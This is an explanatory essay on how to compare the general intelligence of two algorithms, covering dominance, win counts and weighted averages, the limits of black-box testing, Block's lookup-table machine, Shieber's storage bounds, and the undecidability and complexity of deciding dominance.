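# Comparing the general intelligence of two algorithms over all possible inputs

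## What does it mean for one algorithm to be more intelligent than another?

Comparing the general intelligence of two algorithms means deciding which copes better with problems of every kind. People routinely compare chess programs by their ratings and sorting programs by their running times, but each measure applies only to its own field. The claim that algorithm B is more generally intelligent than algorithm A seems to cover every problem that anyone could give them, and the number of such problems is either infinite or too large to work through. Computer scientists, statisticians and psychologists have all worked on parts of this comparison, often with different ideas of what "more intelligent" means.

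### Algorithms, inputs, environments and scores

An algorithm is a procedure exact enough for a computer to carry out. An input is anything an algorithm can receive and respond to, such as a string of bits, a written prompt or a history of earlier moves. A score is a number that measures how well an algorithm did on one input. In *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, Roughgarden (2020) writes Perf(A, z) for the score of algorithm A on input z, and calls the set of scores, one for every possible z, the performance profile of A. Comparing B with A on all inputs means comparing their performance profiles.

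Given two algorithms, each usually performs better than the other on some inputs. MergeSort takes time proportional to n log n to sort n items, whether or not they are already in order. InsertionSort takes time proportional to n on a list that is already in order and to n² in general. InsertionSort is therefore faster on some lists and far slower on others, and Roughgarden holds that almost any pair of algorithms behaves like this under almost any measure of performance.

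An environment is a task that responds to the algorithm's actions with observations and rewards, and the algorithm's score is some total of those rewards. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a small example, the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses the number of heads: 0, 1 or 2. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, a player who always guesses 1 wins half the rounds and a player who always guesses 2 wins a quarter. If each coin instead lands heads with probability *p*, "always 1" wins with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) and "always 2" with probability *p*², so "always 2" does better once *p* exceeds 2/3. Each value of *p* is a separate environment, so there are infinitely many, and neither player is ahead in all of them. A third player who counted the heads and adapted would do well over the whole range, but in the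 early rounds would on average fall a few wins behind the best fixed guess for those coins.

Scoring an algorithm requires choosing how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly learns to earn a reward of 0.9 per cycle, and another that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the totals are about 90 and 36, but the explorer catches up at cycle 640 and stays ahead from then on. Which agent is better depends on the weight given to later rewards, and further observation can't settle that. Speed raises a similar question, since a correct answer that arrives too late may be worth nothing. From here on, we assume that these choices have been made and every input has an agreed score. The remaining problem is how to use so many scores to compare two algorithms.

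### A better chess program or a better poker program?

Yampolskiy (2015) raises this objection in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, which discusses programs that rewrite themselves and have to judge whether the new version is better. He grants that improvement is easy to define for a program with a single job. Such a program improves if it runs faster, uses less memory, makes fewer errors or comes closer to the best solution. In general-purpose software, however, a gain in one area may come with a loss in another. He asks how anyone should rank two systems when one is better at chess and the other at poker, and he calls this obstacle "multidimensionality of optimization".

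Language models provide rough examples of this. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top chess ratings in February 2026 on Game Arena, a public platform where models play each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, a test in which 17 models played 20,000 hands of poker, with Gemini 3 Flash slightly behind. Different organisations ran the two contests under different conditions, and the lead at poker was small, so the two results are only an illustration.

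The contrast is starker with specialised programs. In *ChessArena* (2026), a test of 13 language models over more than 800 games, no model beat Maia-1100, a chess program of human amateur strength. Judged on chess alone, Maia-1100 ranks above all 13, but it can do nothing else, and hardly anyone would call it the more intelligent system. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly compares Google's self-driving system with a theoretical agent designed to learn in any environment. The agent would be a dangerous driver, while Google's system is much better on the road but would do worse than the agent in environments unrelated to driving.

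Yampolskiy goes further and claims that no change is strictly an improvement, because every change trades gains in some areas for losses in others. That is too strong for software in general, since a programmer can correct one wrong entry in a lookup table without making any other answer worse. Whether the claim holds for general intelligence depends on which of at least four meanings "improvement" has.

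### Four readings of "more intelligent"

The statement "B is more intelligent than A" can mean any of the following:

1. **Dominance.** B scores at least as well as A on every input, and better on at least one.
2. **Win count.** B beats A on more inputs than A beats B.
3. **Weighted average.** Each input has a weight, which says how much it counts, and B has the higher average score under those weights.
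4. **Underlying ability.** B has more of some general capacity that shows across many different tasks, and the scores are evidence of that capacity.

A weighting is a rule that assigns a weight to each input. If the weights sum to one, they can also represent the probability of encountering each input, and the weighting is then an input distribution.

The readings lead to different conclusions even in a small example. Suppose A is a competent generalist, B is a chess specialist, and both take five tests scored from 0 to 100. The scores are invented.

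| Task | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Full games of chess | 62 | 91 |
| Chess endgames | 58 | 88 |
| Chess puzzles | 60 | 91 |
| Poker | 61 | 12 |
| Translation | 59 | 8 |

Neither algorithm dominates the other. B wins more tasks, three to two. With equal weights, A has the higher average, 60 against 58, but if each chess task carries a quarter of the weight and the other two tasks an eighth each, A stays at 60 and B rises to 70. Most people would probably favour A on underlying ability, because all of B's wins draw on one skill and B fails at both tasks that do not need it. The count of wins also depends on how the examiner divides the tasks. If the examiner splits poker into three varieties with similar results, A wins four to three.

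The winner of a real contest can also depend on the scoring rule. IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament* describes a computer poker competition with three games, each of which had two rules for naming a winner. One rule looked only at total chips, and the other eliminated competitors one after another according to their losses. Hyperborean won three of the six gold medals, Slumbot won two and Little.Rock won one. If the two rules had agreed in every game, each entrant would have an even number of gold medals, so the rules must have named different winners in at least one game.

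**Dominance** is the strongest claim of the first three. If B dominates A, B also wins the count, and it has the higher average under any weighting that gives every input some weight, so nobody needs to argue about which inputs matter. The computer scientist Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, proposes a close relative, the replacement test. System S1 can replace system S2 at a task if S1 succeeds on every input on which S2 succeeds:

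$$\forall t:\; P(t, S_2(t)) \Rightarrow P(t, S_1(t)),$$

where *t* ranges over all inputs and P is true when the output is a success. (Sifakis also makes the surrounding test context explicit.) The test allows ties everywhere, whereas dominance requires at least one input on which B does better.

So strong a claim rarely holds, and in one important setting it never does. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that, across all environments a computer program could produce, every agent is "Pareto optimal", which means that no other agent dominates it. Suppose that B dominates A. The two must differ somewhere, so take a history of interaction that both would go through and after which they choose different actions. Now construct an environment that replays this history and then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that takes A's action, and nothing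 to an agent that takes any other. A program for this environment exists, because it only has to store one finite history and one action. B does worse than A in this environment, so B does not dominate A. The same construction shows that even an agent that acts at random or does nothing is Pareto optimal.

Yampolskiy's claim about trade-offs is true in that setting. But the result depends on including environments that exist only to reward one arbitrary choice, and it is hard to see why failing in one of those should count against an algorithm. Dominance is possible when each question has a fixed right answer, as with the corrected lookup table, but it can rest on a very small difference. B dominates A by a single entry, and nobody would say that B is noticeably more intelligent.

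Giving up dominance means accepting some losses. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a mathematical treatment of agents that act in unknown environments, argues on practical grounds that a large gain in many environments may be desirable even if it brings a small loss in a few others. A **win count** measures how many environments each algorithm wins but not by how much, so a win by one point counts as much as a win by ninety. A **weighted average** takes account of both, provided that someone can justify the weights.

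One way to avoid choosing weights is to judge each algorithm by its worst score on inputs of a given size. Computer scientists do this routinely, and for sorting it sensibly favours MergeSort. Roughgarden's best-known example of its failure is linear programming, the problem of optimising a linear function under linear constraints. The simplex method solves linear programs with millions of variables in practice, but its running time grows exponentially on certain contrived inputs. The ellipsoid method has a good worst-case guarantee but is not competitive in practice. Judging by the worst case therefore favours the wrong algorithm, because it still implicitly chooses which inputs matter, and it chooses ones that users do not meet.

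A complete pair of performance profiles, together with a weighting, is enough to settle dominance, the count and the average, but settling **underlying ability** also requires some theory of what produces the scores. Legg and Hutter describe intelligence as "a very general ability that affects many kinds of performance", which a tester can estimate by measuring many kinds of performance. They give the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who would remain a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Two players with equal scores at standard chess can thus differ greatly in how well they would play under new rules. Yampolskiy has this reading in mind when he suggests approximating a machine's intelligence through IQ-style tests that correlate with the g factor, the psychologists' name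 for the component that a person's scores on different mental tests have in common. Whether algorithms have any such component is an empirical question.

### How many inputs there are

A string of n bits can take 2ⁿ values, so each additional bit doubles the number of inputs. Ten bits give 1,024 inputs, which a tester can try one by one. Sixty-four bits give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

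Language models accept far longer inputs, made up of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, prompts exactly 1,000 tokens long. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, which is one reason to doubt that every input should count equally. But even if only one prompt in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ made sense, 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would remain.

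These spaces are large but finite, so in principle we can list every input and give each the same weight, and "B wins on more inputs" has a definite meaning. None of this is guaranteed when the space is infinite, as it is when inputs may have any length or when the tasks are all the environments that a program can generate. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers, and A wins on the even ones and B on the odd ones. In the usual order, each wins half the time. If we list the same numbers as 2, 4, 1, 6, 8, 3 and so on, with two even numbers for each odd one, A appears to win two thirds of the time. Equal weights also fail, because the total is infinite if every input has the same positive weight and zero if every input has weight zero. Legg and Hutter conclude that some environments must count for more than others.

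### A running example

In a simple case, algorithms A and B answer yes/no questions. Each question is a 64-bit string with one right answer, and each algorithm always gives the same answer to the same question. The first 8 bits might encode which of 256 kinds of question it is (such as whether a number is prime, or whether White can win a certain five-piece chess endgame) and the other 56 bits the details. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0.

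Whenever A and B disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let G, for gains, be the number of questions only B answers correctly, and L, for losses, the number only A answers correctly. B dominates A if L = 0 and G is at least 1. B wins the count if G is greater than L. With equal weights, B's average exceeds A's by (G − L)/2⁶⁴, so in this example the count and the equally weighted average always rank A and B the same way. Under any other weighting, B has the higher average if the total weight of the gains is greater than the total weight of the losses.

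Suppose that A is right on 70% of all questions and B on 80%. B gets 15% of all questions right that A gets wrong, and A gets 5% right that B gets wrong. B therefore does better on more questions than A does, and its equally weighted average is ten percentage points higher. But B is far from dominating A, since there are about 9 × 10¹⁷ questions that only A gets right. A is the better algorithm for a user who meets each of those questions more than three times as often as each question that only B gets right.

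Whether the gains reflect an underlying ability depends on which questions they come from, which we can't tell from G and L alone. Each kind of question makes up only 1/256 of the total, so gains of 15% must cover at least 39 kinds. Such gains seem to be evidence of a general capacity, unless all 39 kinds are about one narrow subject, such as chess endgames.

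## Why can finite testing not show that one algorithm is at least as good everywhere?

We assume black-box testing, in which the tester chooses inputs and sees outputs but does not see the code. In the 64-bit example, B can dominate A only if it never loses to A. A tester could check this by putting every question to both algorithms, but at a billion questions per second that would take about 585 years. A tester who stops sooner has to draw a conclusion about untested questions.

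### Hiding one mistake

Suppose that there are N possible inputs and the tester has time for q of them, where q is smaller than N. Computer scientists use what they call an adversary argument to show that no choice of tests is good enough:

1. The tester runs A and B on q inputs, and B does at least as well as A on all of them.
2. At least one input remains untested. Call it x, and suppose that A answers it correctly.
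3. Define an algorithm B′ that gives the same output as B on every input except x, and a wrong output on x.
4. B′ passes all q tests with exactly the outputs that B gave, so the evidence fits B′ as well as it fits B.
5. B′ does not dominate A, because A does better on x.

So even if B does dominate A, the tests can't show it. Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help, because B′ has matched B's answers so far and the tester would ask both the same next question. The argument fails if the tester knows that A is wrong on every untested input, since B could not then do worse on any of them. But black-box tests can't establish that, because they reveal no more about A's untested answers than about B's.

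Suppose someone places the one wrong answer of B′ at random, with every input equally likely. The tester cannot infer its location from the correct answers, so q different tests find it with probability exactly q/N. With 64-bit questions, a trillion tests have about a one in 18 million chance of finding it. A year of testing at a billion questions per second raises the chance to about 0.17%, and reaching an even chance at that rate would take about 292 years.

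Most mistakes are easier to find. If an algorithm loses on 5% of questions, as in the earlier example, a tester who asks random questions has a 64% chance of finding a loss within 20 questions and a 99% chance within 90. Testing is therefore a good way to refute a claim of dominance that is badly wrong. It is less useful when the claim is true, or false for only a few inputs.

### Refuting and proving

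A single question that A answers correctly and B does not refutes the claim that B dominates A. B's successes cannot prove the claim while any inputs remain untested. More generally, Sifakis argues that a test can falsify a claim about every state or every run of a system, but only reasoning about a model of the system can establish such a claim. Dominance also requires B to do better than A on at least one input. One test can prove that such an input exists, but testing cannot rule it out unless it covers every input.

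Sifakis considers exhaustive black-box testing possible only for memoryless functions on finite domains. His example is a combinatorial circuit, whose output depends only on its current input. A circuit with 20 input wires has 1,048,576 input patterns, and a computer can try them all in moments. If a system has memory, trying each input once is not enough, because its response may also depend on earlier ones. The tester has to try sequences of inputs, which can be any length.

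Testers often save work by sorting inputs into groups and trying one from each. The 64-bit example has 256 kinds of question, so 256 tests would settle dominance if an algorithm that got one question of a kind right also got all the others right. But that assumption is a claim about untested inputs, and it is false for B′. It also fails for neural networks. Sifakis points to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person can't tell them from the originals, but the network classifies them differently.

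### A recording can match any score in one environment

The tests so far have been separate questions, whereas an environment tests an algorithm over many turns. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves that no single environment is a good enough test by itself, however cleverly designed. In his setting, a deterministic agent is a rule that takes all the rewards and observations so far and gives the next action. A deterministic environment takes all the actions so far and gives the next reward and observation, and the total reward must converge to a finite number whichever agent is acting.

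By Alexander's Lemma 2, for any such environment e and any such agent A, there is an agent B that earns the same total reward as A in e, although B's actions never depend on what it receives. To prove this, let *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and so on be the actions A takes in e, and let B be the agent that takes the same actions in the same order, whatever happens. The first reward and observation arrive before any action, so they are the same for both agents. Both agents then take action *a*₁, and since the response of e depends only on the actions so far, both receive the same second reward and observation. The same reasoning applies on every later turn, so B earns the same rewards as A.

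Alexander gives the example of an environment that is a video game, where the reward is the change in the displayed score. If the game has no randomness, replaying a champion's button presses will earn the champion's score even with the screen off. If intelligence were measured by total reward in a single environment, every agent would therefore be as intelligent as some agent that ignores everything it observes. To avoid this, Alexander uses a comparison that treats the results in infinitely many environments as votes.

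The proof depends on the environment being deterministic. If the environment instead shows a random bit each turn and rewards the agent for repeating it, an agent that looks at the bit is right every time, while a recording is right about half the time.

A recording can also fail when it is tested in several environments. Suppose one environment rewards action 0, another rewards action 1, and the first observation shows which one the agent is in. No fixed sequence of actions does well in both, but a lookup table that chooses actions based on observations does. Such tables extend Alexander's result to any finite set of deterministic environments, provided each test lasts a limited number of turns.

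Suppose we run A in *m* environments, each lasting *T* turns. For every turn, we record in a table A's action and the history of rewards and observations before it. A new agent C looks up its current history in this table and repeats the stored action. If the history is not there, C does nothing useful. The table never holds two different actions for the same history, because A always acts the same way after the same history. By the same turn-by-turn reasoning as before, C earns exactly what A earns in each of the *m* environments.

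For *m* environments of *T* turns each, this table has at most *mT* entries, so 1,000 environments of 10,000 turns need no more than 10 million. C may be useless in every other environment. The table stays this small because the tester fixed the environments in advance and they respond predictably. If the environment could respond in any of *k* ways on each turn, the table would need an entry for every possible history, and there are *kᵀ* histories of length *T*. With ten possible responses and 20 turns, there are already 10²⁰ histories.

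### When a finite set of tests is enough

Finite tests can settle the question if the tester knows something about the inside of the machine. The clearest case is a finite state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states. Each input makes it produce an output and either change state or stay in the same one. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) uses a turnstile as an example. A coin unlocks it, and pushing the bar lets a person through only when it is unlocked.

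Engineers usually test such a machine against a specification S, a complete description, with *n* states, of how it should behave. The machine itself is a black box M, which they can restart before each test. Vaandrager and Melse explain that without further assumptions, no finite set of tests can show that M behaves like S. If the longest test has a million inputs, M might behave like S for a million inputs and differently after that. A turnstile with a hidden counter could do this, but it would need about a million states to count to a million. Knowing that M has at most *m* states therefore limits how many inputs a fault can stay hidden for.

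When S and M receive the same inputs, together they can be in at most *nm* combinations of states. The shortest input sequence that makes their outputs differ cannot pass through the same combination twice before they differ, because leaving out the inputs between the two points would give a shorter sequence that still reaches the difference. It therefore has at most *nm* inputs, and a tester who tries every sequence of that length will find any difference. For a turnstile with two states and two possible inputs, and a black box with at most four states, this means trying 2⁸ = 256 sequences of eight inputs each.

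The same reasoning applies to dominance. Suppose A, B and the rule that marks their answers right or wrong are finite state machines with at most *a*, *b* and *c* states, respectively. If A answers correctly and B does not after some sequence of inputs, the same happens after some sequence of at most *abc* inputs. A finite set of tests can then prove that B is at least as good as A everywhere.

Trying every sequence is rarely practical. With ten states in each machine and ten possible inputs, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sequences. Vaandrager and Melse trace the search for smaller test sets to Moore (1956) and Hennie (1964). They credit Vasilevskii and, independently, Chow (1978) with what engineers now call the W-method. It leads the machine to each state of the specification, tries all short sequences of inputs from there, and then applies further inputs that tell the states apart. *Conformance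 Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives the number of tests as

$$O\!\left(n^2\,|I|^{\,e+1}\right),$$

where |*I*| is the number of possible inputs and *e* = *m* − *n* is the number of extra states that M may have beyond those of the specification. Leaving out the constant factor, a specification with ten states and ten inputs needs about 1,000 tests if M has no extra states. Five extra states raise the number to about 100 million, and ten raise it to about 10 trillion.

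A better testing method can't avoid this exponential growth, as Moore's example of a combination lock shows. A lock that opens only after the right six digits needs only about six states to track how much of the code someone has entered, but a tester who doesn't know the code may have to try all million possibilities. A fault can likewise appear only after a particular sequence of inputs, and each extra state allows that sequence to be one digit longer, which multiplies the number of possibilities by ten.

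The bound on the number of states is also hard to obtain. Vaandrager and Melse point out that a black-box tester usually has no sensible way to keep *m* small, since one more yes/no variable in the program can double the number of states. With 64 such variables, there can be as many states as there are 64-bit questions. They propose assuming instead that every state of M lies within *k* inputs of a state that the tester can reach by a known sequence. The number of states such a machine may have grows exponentially with *k*. They prove that two established test methods, Wp and HSI, find every fault under this assumption, and they give counterexamples for three other methods. The same tests therefore cover far larger machines, but they still miss a lock with a code much longer than *k*. Black-box tests cannot confirm either assumption, so the tester needs some other reason to believe it.

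### Block's lookup-table machine

The agent C resembles, on a smaller scale, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block made famous. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) asks whether behaviour alone can show that a system thinks, not which of two systems is more intelligent. Block has in mind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. To remove the dependence on the judge's skill, he considers the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of verbal inputs.

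Block then describes a machine that has this capacity but, in his opinion, no intelligence. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that someone could type in an hour and keeps those in which the machine's side makes sense. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types the next line. The list is enormous but finite, because a typist can produce only finitely many strings in an hour. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

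An exhaustive test would find the one question on which B′ fails, but it would find nothing wrong with Block's machine, which replies sensibly in every possible conversation of up to an hour. A system that works out its replies and a system that looks them up can score the same on every input up to that length. Neither then dominates the other, and their totals are equal however those inputs are weighted, so the scores don't show any difference in underlying ability.

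Someone might object that the machine succeeds only because the programmers know how long the test will last, and that a fair test would end at a random time. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years. That seems a fair answer to the demand for unlimited tests, but the time limit still matters, because a person can usually keep talking after the hour is up, while the machine has no replies left.

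McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the table really lacks intelligence. If scientists had a working computer model of a human mind, automatic rules for speeding up programs could in principle turn it into a table, without anyone having to think up the replies. McDermott argues that if we were willing to call the model intelligent, we could not simply deny that the optimised version is intelligent. He also notes that the table's success depends on the judges not comparing notes. They might otherwise notice that one table governs all the conversations, for instance if two judges typed the same lines and received identical replies.

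McDermott's argument weakens Block's claim that the table has the intelligence of a toaster, but it does not solve the problem of testing. An hour of conversation does not distinguish the table from the system it copies, whether or not we call the table intelligent.

### How large the table would have to be

Block acknowledges that his machine would be enormous. He cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour-long conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If the machine could exist in some imaginable world, the capacity to respond sensibly is not the same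 thing as intelligence.

However, a tester deals with systems that exist in this world, so the size of the table is useful evidence. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that a real conversation could still rule it out.

His argument begins with a judge who draws at random from all possible conversations. If a system responds sensibly to most of a large sample, it can almost certainly respond sensibly to more than a small fraction of them all. A machine that relies on memory must therefore have stored replies for a large fraction of them. It has to be ready for questions the judge might have asked, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the test, while the number actually asked grows only in proportion to it.

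Shieber then calculates how long a conversation has to be before no such store could fit in the universe. He supposes that a bit of information takes up no less than the smallest volume that has any meaning in quantum theory, with sides of about 10⁻³⁵ metres, which allows 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could affect any given place has a volume of less than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres. Together these figures give 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. Since *b* bits of conversation allow 2ᵇ possibilities, the store is exhausted when

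$$b \approx \log_2 10^{200} \approx 670.$$

English carries about one bit of information per character, so 670 bits is about 670 characters, or 140 words. At an ordinary speaking rate, that is less than a minute of conversation.

The result hardly depends on the physics, because each additional bit of conversation doubles the storage the machine needs. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a conversation of about 800 words would exceed its capacity. Shieber repeated the calculation in a supplement to *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) and got a limit of about 37 seconds of conversation, or 27 seconds after allowing for the time signals take to reach distant parts of the storage. At a terabit per cubic centimetre, less than six seconds of conversation would fill a ball of memory one mile in radius.

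Block suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, so that the tapes could fit into a space the size of a head. According to Shieber, current physics rules this out too, because a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely the matter inside is divided.

A system that handles several minutes of truly unpredictable conversation must therefore be producing its replies from something far more compact than a list of them. This is strong evidence about the inside of a black box, drawn only from its outputs and a very weak assumption about physics, but it does not show what the compact thing is. Shieber says that he has removed one objection to the Turing test and that others may still succeed. Block suggests that a much smaller set of stored replies, combined with conversational tricks, might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread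 questions. Shieber's calculation does not apply to such a hybrid.

### Unannounced questions

Shieber's argument also depends on the judge's questions being random and secret. He compares a test without these safeguards to a "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics that the system's makers have prepared. The transcript may look impressive, but an onlooker cannot tell how the questioner chose the questions. Shieber concludes that only the questioner can be sure of the result.

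*General intelligence test*, a 2013 forum post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, reaches a similar conclusion less formally. Armstrong writes that anyone who has the questions in advance can craft an algorithm to answer them. A judge has the advantage of being able to pick any conversation from a huge space, and passing is stronger evidence when there are fewer restrictions on what the test might be. Armstrong worries that ordinary conversation may not be varied enough, since the internet supplies millions of examples, and he recommends testing a system on problems outside the field its makers prepared it for.

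An earlier post, *The flawed Turing test*, gives the example of a system built to track rats across a city. If that system unexpectedly passed a Turing test, it would be remarkable evidence of general ability. A pass by a system designed to pass the test would be weaker evidence.

Keeping the 64-bit questions secret makes the test much harder to pass with a lookup table. If the tester announces 20 questions, a table with 20 entries answers them all. If the tester draws them at random and keeps them secret, even a table with a trillion correct answers covers only about one question in 18 million. An algorithm using that table would have to guess almost every time, and the chance of guessing 20 yes/no answers correctly is about one in a million.

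Armstrong wants to use such tests to define general intelligence as not behaving stupidly in a new environment. Readers of the post objected that people also fail at unfamiliar tasks, even ordinary ones such as finding a typo in a web page's code, and that nobody had defined "stupidly". Armstrong accepts that generality is a matter of degree and that his definition needs more work. These objections don't undermine the case for unannounced questions, which depends only on how hard it is to prepare for a question that could be almost anything.

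### A program with one exception

Secret questions and the size of the universe are both effective against a program that has memorised too few answers, but not against B′, which answers every question as B does except for x. A programmer can write B′ by adding one line to B that gives the opposite answer if the input is x. Since x is only 64 bits long, B′ is almost as compact as B. If B passes a test of 20 random questions, B′ also passes unless one of the 20 is x, which has a probability of about one in 10¹⁸.

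Shieber's standard of success is also much weaker than dominance. For the sake of argument, he credits a system with a general capacity if it responds sensibly to half of all possible conversations, and he notes that people fall short of 100%. Even a much higher standard would not establish dominance. An algorithm that is right on 99.9999% of the 64-bit questions still gets about 18 trillion of them wrong, and A may be right on any of those. One such question is enough to refute dominance, and B′ has only one. Someone who could read the code of B′ might notice the extra line within minutes.

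## Can reading the code settle what testing cannot?

A reader of B′'s code can see the line that makes it fail on x, but can't always tell from the code whether such a line ever takes effect. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers of any size, and a program contains an instruction to answer wrongly if the input is an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. To find out whether this instruction ever causes a mistake, the reader would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742.

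### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved a general limit on what anyone can learn from code. His theorem covers properties of a program's behaviour, meaning which output it gives for each input and on which inputs it runs forever. Such a property is trivial if every program has it or no program does. All nontrivial properties are undecidable, so for any one of them, no single program can read the code of an arbitrary program and always report correctly whether that program has the property.

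The proof starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Suppose that a program H could always answer it. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

Suppose some program could always tell whether another program is flawless, meaning that it answers every question correctly. For any machine M, we can write a program that first runs M to the end, ignores the result, and then answers questions flawlessly. This program is flawless if M halts, and never answers anything if M runs forever. The recogniser would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same reasoning works for other properties of a program's behaviour, such as whether it dominates a fixed program A,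 as long as some programs dominate A and others do not.

The theorem covers only facts about what a program computes, which Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, distinguishes from how it computes it. The number of internal states a machine has, for example, is not a property of its behaviour, and anyone can count them. Fox also stresses that the theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but does not rule out finding the answer for a particular one.

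### Programs that always halt

Rice's proof uses programs that may never answer, whereas A and B have so far answered every question. Dominance remains undecidable even if we know that both programs always finish. Let the inputs be the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let each question have one right answer that is easy to compute, such as whether the number is even. Take any machine M that needs at least one step to halt, and define two programs:

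- A answers 0 wrongly and every other number correctly.
- B, when given the number *n*, runs M for *n* steps. If M has halted by then, B answers wrongly. Otherwise it answers correctly.

B always finishes, because it never runs M for more than *n* steps. It also beats A on input 0, since M has not yet taken a step. If M never halts, B is right on every input and dominates A. If M halts at step *t*, B is wrong and A is right on *t* and every larger number, so B does not dominate A. A program that could always decide whether one algorithm dominates another would therefore solve the halting problem.

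Even a tiny machine can make B look flawless for a long time. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) mentions a machine with five states, not counting its halting state, that runs for 47,176,870 steps and then stops. If M is this machine, B is right on the first 47,176,870 inputs and wrong on all the rest. The paper also mentions a six-state machine, found by Pavel Kropitz in 2010, that stops only after more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. A tester could write down a number large enough to make B fail, but B would have to run M for that many steps before it answered.

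If B loses to A somewhere, a computer that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find a loss. If B never loses, the search never ends, and only a proof can settle the question. But any formal system that proves only true statements, and whose proofs a computer can check, will lack a proof for some pair of programs A and B in which B never loses. If the system had a proof for every such pair, a computer could search for a loss and for a proof at the same time. One search would always succeed, which would again solve the halting problem.

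Weighted averages are easier to compare. Suppose input *n* has weight 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so the weights sum to one. The first 30 inputs then carry all but about a billionth of the total weight, so running A and B on those 30 gives each average to within a billionth. A's average is one half, because A is wrong only on input 0. If M runs for at least 30 steps, B's average is within a billionth of 1, so B is clearly ahead whether or not M ever halts.

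The same method works whenever the programs always finish, the scores lie between 0 and 1, and a computer can calculate both the scores and the weights, which must sum to one. It may take impractically long, and it may never settle whether two averages are exactly equal. But it can always show either that B is ahead or that B's lead, if any, is smaller than one percentage point.

### When there are finitely many inputs

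With 64-bit questions, a computer can in principle try every input, so nothing is undecidable. Melo, Máximo and colleagues make the same point about ordinary neural networks in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). Such a network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops, so if its inputs are L bits long, a computer can check all 2ᴸ of them. They call this decidable but intractable.

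Reading the code would still be valuable if it gave the answer much faster than trying every input. We can study this with Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that turn *n* input bits into one output bit. Suppose A and B are circuits and a third circuit gives the right answers.

A circuit F is satisfiable if at least one input makes it output 1. Suppose the right answer for every input is 1, A always outputs 1, and B outputs the opposite of F. B is wrong exactly where F outputs 1, so B is at least as good as A on every input if and only if F is unsatisfiable. Full dominance also requires B to beat A on some input, so we add one more input bit. When this bit is 1, A outputs 0 and B outputs 1, and when it is 0, both behave as before.

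A yes/no problem is in the class coNP if every "no" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Whether B is at least as good as A on every input is in this class, because the evidence for "no" is a single input on which A is right and B is wrong. Unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, which means it is in coNP and a computer can efficiently translate every other problem in the class into it. Since we have just translated unsatisfiability into a comparison of A and B, the comparison is coNP-complete too.

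An efficient method for comparing any two circuits in this way would therefore solve every problem in coNP efficiently. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, although nobody has proved it. Most also believe that some true claims of this kind have no short proof, so even someone who knew that B never loses might be unable to convince anyone else quickly.

**Counting wins** is at least as hard in the worst case. Suppose the right answer to every question is still 1, A outputs the first bit of its input, and B outputs whatever F outputs. A is right on exactly half of all inputs, so B is right on more inputs than A if and only if F outputs 1 on more than half of them. Deciding whether a circuit does this is the majority satisfiability problem, which is complete for the complexity class PP.

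To show that the comparison is itself in PP, we can translate it back. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of inputs on which A and B are right. Build a circuit with one extra input bit. When the extra bit is 0, it outputs 1 if B is right, and when the extra bit is 1, it outputs 1 if A is wrong. It therefore outputs 1 on *b* + (2ⁿ − *a*) of its 2ⁿ⁺¹ inputs, and

$$b + (2^n - a) > 2^n \iff b > a.$$

Deciding whether B is right on more inputs than A is therefore PP-complete. Because PP contains coNP, comparing the exact counts is at least as hard as deciding dominance.

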